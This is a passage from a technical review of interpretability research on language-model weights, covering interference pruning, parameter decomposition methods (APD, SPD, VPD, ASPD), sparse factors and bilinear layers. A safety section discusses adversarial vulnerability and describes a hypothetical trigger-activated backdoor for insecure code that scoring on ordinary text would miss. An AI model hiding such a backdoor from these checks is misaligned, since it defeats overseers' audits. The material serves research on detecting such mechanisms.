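Turner and colleagues used the second definition of interference and measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the weight's contribution to each logit on a given input, p lists the model's probabilities for the next token, and E is the average over the text. Var_p(a) is the variance of the contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability:

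Var_p(a) = Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ)²

If a weight w feeds only one logit j, from a source with activation s, the formula reduces to

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight therefore has little effect if it only ever promotes a token that the rest of the model considers very unlikely.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the weight improves the predictions, and a negative value means that it makes them worse. For a weight that feeds one logit, it is

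helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × (1 if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)]

In the following made-up case, the source has an activation of 1:

| | Large weight, unlikely token | Smaller weight, likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 4 | 1 |
| Probability the model gives the token | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| How often the token is correct | never | 30% |
| Effectiveness | 0.0008 | 0.105 |
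| Helpfulness | −0.0001 | 0.090 |

The first weight, which resembles the one from "IN" to "utions", is four times as large as the second, but its effect on the predictions is less than a hundredth as strong. The second weight is helpful only on average. Removing it raises the loss by 0.79 when its token is correct, but lowers the loss by 0.21 when another token is correct. Real weights often help in some cases and hurt in others, so the researchers needed a lot of text to find out whether a weight was helpful overall. They measured effectiveness for every weight on about 537 million tokens, but had the resources to measure helpfulness only for samples of weights, on up to a billion tokens.

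### What sorting by effectiveness shows

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and all the top tokens were plausible continuations in capitals.

Sorting virtual weights by effectiveness wasn't always necessary. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were already helpful ones, connecting it to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, sorting wasn't enough. Its largest weights were to Arabic-script tokens, and sorting moved these down the list but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

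A feature that responds to line breaks in computer code shows that raw weights can be misleading. Its weight from the line-break token is small, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. But input from positions through the attention heads almost exactly cancels the direct input from positions. The most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. When the text is code, attention excites the feature at line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep it off at the other whitespace. ERA and TWERA would not show this inhibition, so Turner and colleagues recalculated whether the feature would turn on without a given weight.

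The pattern was similar across the model. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, so no single cut-off separates them.

### How much remains after pruning

The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss on new text was about 3.38 nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm.

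| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

This worked much better than removing the smallest weights first. But even after the researchers removed 85% of the weights, the model still had about 17 times as many connections as the original network had parameters. When they kept only 1%, roughly the original network's parameter count, the model performed much worse.

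A better measure than effectiveness might not greatly reduce the number of connections to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. Some of these values were so close to zero that they could be due to chance, but tens of percent remained even when the researchers counted only statistically significant ones. If every helpful weight matters, someone would still have to interpret tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

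Most of the helpful weights have very little effect, so the researchers also looked at "helpfulness mass", the sum of all the positive helpfulness values. They estimated that 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) account for 90% of this mass, and 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. The lower figure is encouraging because it is less than three times the number of original parameters. But it is based on about 190 weights in the sample, and keeping only those 8 million weights might not preserve 90% of the model's performance, since the effects of removing several weights don't simply add up. Finding them would also require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even in this model.

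Turner and colleagues concluded that filtering alone probably won't produce a sparse model, and that researchers need a better basis, meaning a better set of units to connect. For example, suppose that each of 1,000 tokens that end words makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" and another for "a new word begins" reduces this to 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two units, and 1,000 out of the second. Filtering can't produce this simpler description, because the original weights are not interference.

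The network may not be typical. It has only one layer, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, whereas interference in the toy networks became more regular with longer training. Some of the transcoder's features were also polysemantic, so part of the density may come from poor features. But poor features can't explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", which connects two tokens directly without using the transcoder.

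### Whether interference matters for safety

Olah and colleagues suggested that researchers checking whether a model is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended, could probably ignore interference weights. Training favours real weights because they reduce the loss, whereas interference is a by-product that makes the network perform worse. A harmful plan learned during training should therefore depend mainly on real weights. But the researchers were not fully convinced of this claim and said it needed serious scrutiny. They also thought that a global analysis of large models might be possible only if the claim is true.

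One reason for doubt is that interference may help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. If feature j has direction vⱼ and the other active features have directions vᵢ and strengths aᵢ, a readout of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's readout. On ordinary inputs, it is usually small enough for a negative bias to cancel, but an attacker can choose an input that makes many small terms add up. For example, if 50 other features are each active at a strength of 0.1 and each overlap with that feature by 0.1, they add 0.5 to its readout, although each contributes only 0.01.

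In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In the image network ResNet18, attacks with many small steps activated 2.8 times as many sparse autoencoder features in the last stage as ordinary images did. Autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately than those of the standard network, which suggests that the robust versions have less superposition. But no one knows how to change superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

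In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small linear networks from the overlaps between class directions. An optimiser found almost the same attacks, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. They also found the predicted structure in image transformers, mostly ones with a narrow layer added to force superposition. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

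Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks made for one network worked on another in 5% to 98% of cases, depending on how similarly the two networks arranged their features. Correlations in the training data can push networks towards similar arrangements, so two language models trained on similar text from different random seeds might share some of their interference. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence that a connection is real than it was in the toy networks, whose features were uncorrelated.

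Reducing interference may mean losing features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped all 70 weak features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. These networks became more robust by representing fewer features, not by representing the same features with connections that interfered less. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the attacks could easily overwhelm the weak ones, and the split may be less clear in real data.

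The measurements can also miss weights that matter for safety. Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a particular collection of text, so a low score means only that a weight matters little on that text. Suppose a model writes insecure code when it sees a certain trigger, and the trigger activates a feature that is otherwise always off. If the trigger never appears in the text used for scoring, every weight from that feature has an effectiveness of zero, and pruning would remove those weights first.

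## Splitting the parameters themselves into components, 2025 to 2026

When Turner and colleagues called for better units, other researchers were already looking for them in the parameters themselves. One group tried to write a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. These parts have the same shape as the weights, so they describe the network itself rather than a transcoder trained to imitate it. The group worked first at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

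### A network as a sum

The group's first method dates from January 2025. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looked for parameter components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Anyone can run the network with only some of the components by using their sum as the weights and leaving the nonlinear functions in place. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. In parameter space, that fact could still be a single vector. Removing the vector should change the output for inputs that require the fact and no others.

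The weights can be split into a sum in many ways. A single weight of 3, for example, equals 1 + 2 or 5 − 2. So the researchers asked for three properties. First, the components should add up to the original weights. The researchers call this faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than matching the network's computation. Second, the network should need as few components as possible on each input. Third, each component should be simple, meaning its matrices have low rank and it spans few layers.

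### Ranking components by gradient

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition or APD, repeats these steps during training:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each component contributes to the output on the current inputs.
2. Add up the k components with the highest estimates and run the network with only those.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses: the distance between their sum and θ, the difference between the two networks' outputs, and a penalty on the singular values of the active components, which pushes them towards low rank.

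Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the familiar network that compresses features into fewer dimensions and recovers them with ReLU(WᵀWx + b), here with five features in two dimensions. When only the third feature is active, Wx uses only the third column of W, so the natural components are the five columns. SVD can't find them, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions. APD found all five, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but its versions were about 11% too short.

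A harder test used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Each function used several neurons, each of which also helped compute other functions. APD still found a component for each function. Removing half of the components usually did little harm if the components for the active inputs remained. But some components also contained part of a second function, and this happened more often when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers.

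APD was impractical for anything larger. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The results also depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

### Removing random amounts

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced all three of these ingredients. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into parts of rank one:

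W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix that reads along v and writes along u. A full-sized component of a 768 × 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one part needs only 3,840. Unlike the pieces that SVD produces, the parts don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices has to be put together from several parts afterwards.

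SPD has no k. It trains a small added network for each part to predict the part's causal importance g on each input, a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that removing any amount of the part should leave the output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that the part has to stay. To check the predictions, SPD multiplies each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2, the mask can fall anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty on Σ gᵖ, with p a positive constant, pushes every importance towards zero. A part therefore keeps a high importance only if removing some of it does damage. This replaces the gradient estimate with a direct test.

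SPD recovered the five columns with almost exactly the right length. It also succeeded on two networks where APD had failed, one for a three-layer version of the 100-function task and one with an extra matrix between the two uses of W. Results for the multilayer networks still varied with the random starting point.

The two methods split the 50 neurons' output matrix differently. APD split it into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD split it into 50 parts that are active together on every input, so they effectively form a single mechanism that writes out all the neurons' results. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's result is correct and that APD's came from a badly chosen k. But SPD also splits this matrix into roughly one part per function when the penalty on importance is too strong. They can tell that the penalty is too strong because SPD then reproduces the network's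 output less well. Still, a researcher who didn't already have a view about the right answer would have to choose how much error to accept.

### Why unneeded parts can't just be removed together

A simpler test would remove every part with low importance at once and check that the output stays the same. Two parts that cancel show what is wrong with this. Suppose that a network computes

y = z + 5x₁ − 5x₂

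and that the decomposition has one part for each term. On an input with z = 2 and x₁ = x₂ = 1:

| Part that reads x₁ | Part that reads x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 2 |
| removed | removed | 2 |
| removed | kept | −3 |
| kept | removed | 7 |

Removing both parts doesn't change the output, so both would count as unneeded under the simple test. But they cancel only because x₁ happens to equal x₂. If x₁ rises to 2, the network outputs 7, while an explanation without these parts still predicts 2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that every combination of the unneeded parts can be removed, partly or fully. Under that rule, both parts are important.

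A lookup table would also pass the simple test. For each training input, someone could invent a component that produces the right output on that input, and give it an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component could make them all add up to the network's weights. This decomposition would pass perfectly without explaining how the network works. It fails the stricter test because components invented for other inputs stay partly switched on and make the output wrong.

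The stricter rule could also, in principle, let researchers combine explanations of single prompts into an account of a whole behaviour. If the parts in S₁ explain one input and those in S₂ explain another, the network should still work on both inputs when it keeps all the parts from both sets together.

### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks don't enforce this rule well when there are many parts. Suppose that 1,000 unneeded parts each change some output by 0.01, half raising it and half lowering it. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.1. Removing only the parts that lower it raises it by 5, but random sampling will almost never produce that combination.

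The group's third method, published in April 2026, searches for such combinations. It is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. On each input it uses gradients to adjust the masks so that they do as much damage as possible, though no mask may go below its part's importance. Training then makes the parts withstand this attack. VPD has five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
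| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the most damaging masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance | parts with high importance on an input |
| Frequency | parts that are important on many inputs |
| Remainder | the difference between the sum of the parts and the original matrix |

VPD keeps the remainder as an extra component, so that the sum is exact, and treats it as unneeded on every input.

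The frequency loss is included because rank one doesn't guarantee that a part contains only one mechanism. Two mechanisms that write in the same direction, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, add up to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some decompositions. Apart from a constant, a part that is fully important on N tokens adds N log₂(1 + N) to this loss. If two mechanisms are each needed on 7 tokens, with no overlap, one merged part adds 14 × log₂ 15, or about 55, while two separate parts add 2 × 7 × log₂ 8 = 42. The importance loss alone would be 14 in both cases.

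### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and on average 205 were important at each token position.

The model's loss depends on which parts remain. The last column of the table gives the share of its original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

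| Weights | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.72 to 2.94 is large enough to return the model to its performance early in training. Parts that are each rated as having zero importance evidently do something together.

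A long adversarial search does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of roughly 8. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore ruins the model's predictions, so the condition for combining local explanations holds only against a weak adversary.

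It isn't clear how strong the adversary should be. The 1,000 small effects in the earlier example could just be interference between features, in which case a strict test would reject a decomposition that is accurate for every practical purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people will want to make. That is reasonable for someone editing a model, but less reassuring for someone trying to rule out a hidden mechanism, who doesn't know in advance which combinations matter.

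When the researchers trained VPD and transcoders on their usual objectives, VPD increased the model's loss less for the same number of active units, regardless of how they counted those units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on the output of each layer. When the researchers tested both methods on the same objective used in training, across a range of objectives, VPD no longer did better. It still did better when the training and test objectives differed.

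A clearer advantage of VPD is that the number of parts it uses barely changes with the number available. A larger transcoder dictionary tends to split broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the size the researcher picks. When the researchers varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times the original, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). We would hope to see a stable count if the parts reflect something in the network, but it doesn't show that they are the right parts.

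### Attention without heads

VPD also splits attention matrices, which transcoders leave alone. If one part of the query matrix reads along v_Q and writes along u_Q, and one part of the key matrix does the same along v_K and u_K, the pair adds

(v_Q · h(t)) × (u_Qᵀ R u_K) × (v_K · h(s))

to a head's attention score from position t to position s. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The middle factor is fixed by the weights and the distance, while the outer factors depend on the text. In the second layer, 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use, which makes 720 pairs for each head, few enough to plot.

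One pair is active on almost every token and directs attention towards the most recent ones. It does this in several heads, although only one of them looks like a typical previous-token head. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, whereas removing any other query part changed the average attention very little. A circuit that treats each head as a single node would split this mechanism across several nodes.

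### How the model chooses "her"

The researchers drew attribution graphs between the parts to follow a computation through all four layers. Each edge's value is the gradient of the later part's activation with respect to the earlier part's, multiplied by the earlier part's activation and its importance. The gradient is calculated with routes through other parts blocked. Each graph describes a single prompt and has the same weaknesses as other attribution graphs.

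One prompt was "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the parts needed for this one prediction, using adversarial masks, and ended up with 150. The two strongest routes to "her" begin at different words:

- From "princess", the information passes through the first MLP layer to the value matrix of the last attention layer. The query and key parts involved are active on almost every token, so the information seems to move forward through ordinary attention to the previous token. Removing the last part on this route changes the model's top prediction to "his".
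- From "lost", parts in the first and third MLP layers respond to verbs and make a pronoun more likely.

When the researchers repeated the search without the adversary, they got a graph of only six parts, almost exactly the strongest ones on these two routes. Those six parts alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. Under adversarial masks, however, that probability falls below 0.0005, while the graph of 150 parts still gives 0.443. A search with random masks found 14 parts, which failed in the same way. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but the network also has to suppress other pathways that would predict something else. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because most circuit searches remove everything outside the circuit at once.

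The same search on "The prince lost his crown" found 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions. The small six-part graph for "prince" predicts "his" even when the prompt contains "princess", which suggests that "his" is the model's default and "princess" has to override it. Nobody has yet explained all 150 parts, even for this one word in a four-layer model.

### Editing one part by hand

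Since the parts belong to the network's own weights, an engineer can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in an MLP output matrix that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction v and replaced its write direction u with one that promotes the letter "o":

W′ = W − uvᵀ + u_new vᵀ

The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, it did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere.

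The edit works, but training works better when there are enough examples. The researchers chose this task because the model had a handful of parts devoted to emoticons. Most behaviours probably don't have such a small, dedicated set of parts, and the 150 parts behind "her" would be much harder to edit.

### Tying each part to a feature

In September 2026, a group from the University of Florida proposed a method for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone can't determine the right decomposition, because a matrix can be split in many ways. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition or ASPD, learns features and rank-one parts together. A single sparse encoder decides both which features are active and which parts are switched on, so each part belongs to one feature that it reads or writes. The output of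 a matrix for input x becomes

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares ŷ with the real output of that matrix, instead of waiting to see the effect on the model's final prediction, and also requires the features to reconstruct the activations.

To find connections, Cao and colleagues score each pair of parts. If e₁ = g₁(v₁ · x) is the strength with which part 1 writes, its interaction with a later part 2 is

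E[g₂e₁] × (u₁ · v₂)

For example, suppose part 1 writes with strengths 2, 0, 4 and 1 on four tokens, and part 2 is active on all but the third. The average is (2 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If u₁ · v₂ is 0.8, the score is 0.6. The formula is nearly the same as expected residual attribution, which Ameisen and colleagues used for transcoder features, and it misses inhibition in the same way.

The researchers tested ASPD on one matrix from each of three models. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2. In the editing test, they removed the parts most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how well the effect was confined to that feature, compared with removing random parts.

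| Matrix | Intruder score: ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | Editing ratio: ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than chance on the larger models. VPD's own developers had found its parts about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they decomposed a whole small model, while here a rival group applied the method to single matrices of bigger ones. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD made its parts slightly easier to interpret, but still much harder than ASPD's. ASPD's lead over transcoders is much less consistent than its lead over VPD. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder can be written as a special case of their formula.

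ASPD gets these results without a loss that makes the parts add up to the original matrix, and without testing the parts under random or adversarial removal. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's losses but left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. But those losses were the reason for thinking that VPD's parts belong to the network. Without them, ASPD learns a sparse imitation of each matrix and is open to the same doubts about faithfulness as a transcoder.

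### The indirect-object circuit in weights

The most detailed use of ASPD so far is on the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had described in terms of whole attention heads. Cao and colleagues split each of the model's 72 attention and MLP matrices into 6,144 parts, 442,368 in total, and examined the parts inside heads that Wang and colleagues had included in the circuit.

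One induction head has a query part that is active on names and a key part that is active on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. An output part of the same head and one from a duplicate-token head feed two value parts of an S-inhibition head. Those value parts respond to names and pronouns, more strongly when a name is repeated. The S-inhibition head's outputs then reach the queries of the name mover heads, as in the original circuit.

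These links are narrower than the edges between whole heads, because each has one write direction and one read direction. The evidence for them is uneven. The researchers tested some query and key parts by removing them from the weights, but the evidence for many of the links between heads comes from interaction scores, attribution patching and probes. Some parts are also too broad. For example, the key part responds to a token after any name, although the task requires finding the token that followed "John". The researchers also knew which heads to examine, so the result doesn't show that ASPD could find an unknown circuit.

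### Sparse factors and the shape of the loss

A method from August 2026 does without importance values altogether. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix W by a product AB, in which most entries of both A and B are zero. They minimise

E ‖hW − hAB‖²

over a small sample of real activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one path. A path that reads from 20 coordinates and writes to 30 stands for 600 weights but has only 50 connections. All paths stay on for every input, and researchers pick out a circuit afterwards by scoring the paths on a task.

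Yan and colleagues report that their method matches transcoders and other methods while using less than 1% as much data. Their circuits generally needed fewer connections for the same performance on a task, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. A version that uses no data minimises the difference between W and AB. Like the Florida group, they had trouble with VPD, which in its original form didn't reproduce single matrices well enough for them to compare circuits.

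One weakness of counting connections this way is that the result depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the computation. Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary. A rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged would usually stop the factors from being sparse. A small number of connections still makes the circuit easier to read.

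Other researchers use the loss to find which changes to the parameters matter. Local loss landscape decomposition, published by Chrisman and colleagues in 2025, takes the gradient of the difference between the network's output and a baseline output. It then looks for low-rank directions in parameter space such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any given input. But gradients describe only the effects of small changes. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that SPD instead removes parts and checks what happens.

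The learning coefficient λ, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how freely the parameters can vary without increasing the loss. The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With two weights and the loss (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², λ is 1. With the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², it is ½, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The local learning coefficient measures this freedom near the parameters of one trained network, and George Wang and colleagues (2024) refined it so that it can be measured on a chosen subset of the data. It gives a number for the network or a component but doesn't divide the network into parts. The theory partly inspired SPD, which looks for parts that are free to vary on most inputs.

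### Whether shared weights form a sum

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, which may be false under superposition. In the smallest counterexample, from Olah and colleagues, two opposed features share one weight.

The same problem appears with the three features at 120 degrees to each other in two dimensions. Suppose that a layer only has to pass them on unchanged, so that its matrix is the identity I. If feature i has direction dᵢ, a separate part that copies it at full strength is dᵢdᵢᵀ. But the three parts together are too large:

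d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ = 1.5 I

To make the sum correct, each part has to shrink to two thirds of its size. When only the first feature is active, its part then delivers two thirds of the signal, and the other two supply the rest. An input with one feature therefore needs all three parts, so there is no sparse decomposition into one part per feature.

This was the extra matrix in the toy network that SPD solved and APD didn't. The network passed five features through this 2 × 2 identity matrix, which SPD split into two parts that work together on almost every input. Bushnaq and colleagues count this as the right answer, and for this network they have a good case, because the layer performs one operation, copying, and the five features have their own parts in the neighbouring matrix. But finding how individual features are connected through such a layer still requires multiplying directions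 together, which produces interference weights of the kind that Turner and colleagues measured.

The objection is stronger if a matrix does different things to features that share the same dimensions. Nobody has shown how common this is in language models. VPD's parts add up almost exactly to the original matrices, but that doesn't settle the question, because any matrix can be written as a sum in countless ways. The collapse under adversarial search could come from shared weights of this kind or from imperfect training.

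ASPD avoids the problem by not requiring the parts to sum to the original weights. In the example, it could learn all three copying parts at full strength and, when only one feature is active, reproduce the output exactly by switching on only that feature's part. However, using these parts to edit the real weights can disturb other features. Subtracting d₁d₁ᵀ from the identity matrix removes the first feature but also turns d₂ into d₂ + 0.5d₁, even though that part is only supposed to affect the first feature.

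## Training networks whose weights can be read, 2024 to 2026

The methods described so far all analyse a trained network as it is. Some researchers have instead changed the network so that its weights are easier to read from the start. One approach replaces the nonlinear function in each MLP layer with a multiplication. Another trains networks in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

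### Layers that multiply

Many current language models use gated MLP neurons, which compute σ(g)u from two weighted sums of the input, g and u. A bilinear layer leaves out σ and multiplies the two sums. Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) worked out how to interpret them from their weights.

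If neuron a has input weights w_a and v_a, its activation is

(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ w_ai v_aj xᵢxⱼ

Each neuron in a bilinear layer is a table of weights, one for every pair of inputs, and the whole layer is a three-way array with entries b_aij = w_ai v_aj. This formula holds for every input. *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024) explains that a ReLU layer has no such formula, and the only way to find its output is to supply an input and see which neurons turn on.

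To study one output, such as the score for a particular digit, the researcher picks its direction and adds up the neurons' tables according to how strongly each neuron writes in that direction. If u_a is that strength for neuron a, then

Q = Σ_a u_a w_a v_aᵀ

output = xᵀQx

Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of the two matching entries in Q affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average makes Q symmetric without changing the layer. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so the output becomes

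λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends on one direction in the input, and there are no interactions left between the directions.

A single neuron that computes x₁x₂ is a simple example. It has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and its output is ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²:

| (x₁, x₂) | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
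| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

This is another way to compute "both inputs are on", because the two terms cancel when just one input is on, and only the positive term remains when both are on.

### Reading digits and a negation

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small networks with a single bilinear layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5, drawn as images, showed its horizontal top stroke in two positions, then its bottom curve. One negative eigenvector showed an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has a straight stroke. Networks trained from different random seeds had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8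 to 0.9.

The eigenvectors also showed that networks trained without added noise relied partly on stray pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. Without running the network, the researchers used this to build a pattern of edge pixels by hand that made it misread digits. This shows that weights can reveal faults a test set might miss, though adding noise during training also made many of the eigenvectors look like strokes.

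In language models the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both and computed the interactions between their features. One output feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its largest interactions pair input features for negation with input features that promote words such as "bad". Input features of the same kind interact little, so the output feature needs both kinds. The eigenvalues of its interaction matrix resemble those of the product x₁x₂, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative value (−0.66). Using only the two corresponding eigenvectors, the researchers predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations.

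They chose this circuit by hand, but also checked output features more broadly in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. This simplicity may depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. In one experiment, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed its reconstruction error. The researchers could not fully explain this.

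### What the multiplication costs

Removing the nonlinear function reduces performance only slightly. In a six-layer transformer with roughly 30 million parameters, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated layer. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss. When Pearce and colleagues gave both versions the same training time, the difference almost disappeared.

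*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that gated layers remain the default in deployed models, so anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train a network from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had already found a possible way to convert an existing model instead. The gate in many models computes z × sigmoid(βz), which becomes the linear function z/2 when β is zero. They gradually reduced β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on another 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its gates, and the gap was still shrinking. They tried only one schedule, so it is unknown how much conversion would ultimately raise the loss.

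Replacing a transformer's MLPs with bilinear ones leaves its attention and normalisation unchanged. Later researchers also replaced ordinary attention with a bilinear version. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that transformers built entirely from bilinear parts perform about as well as standard ones on text.

Bilinear layers do not solve superposition either. The eigenvectors for one output have to be perpendicular, like singular vectors, and Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector may have several meanings. The layers also still have far too many connections to read directly. Each layer of the six-layer model has about 3.1 million MLP weights, but its interaction array has 134 million entries.

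### Keeping one weight in a thousand

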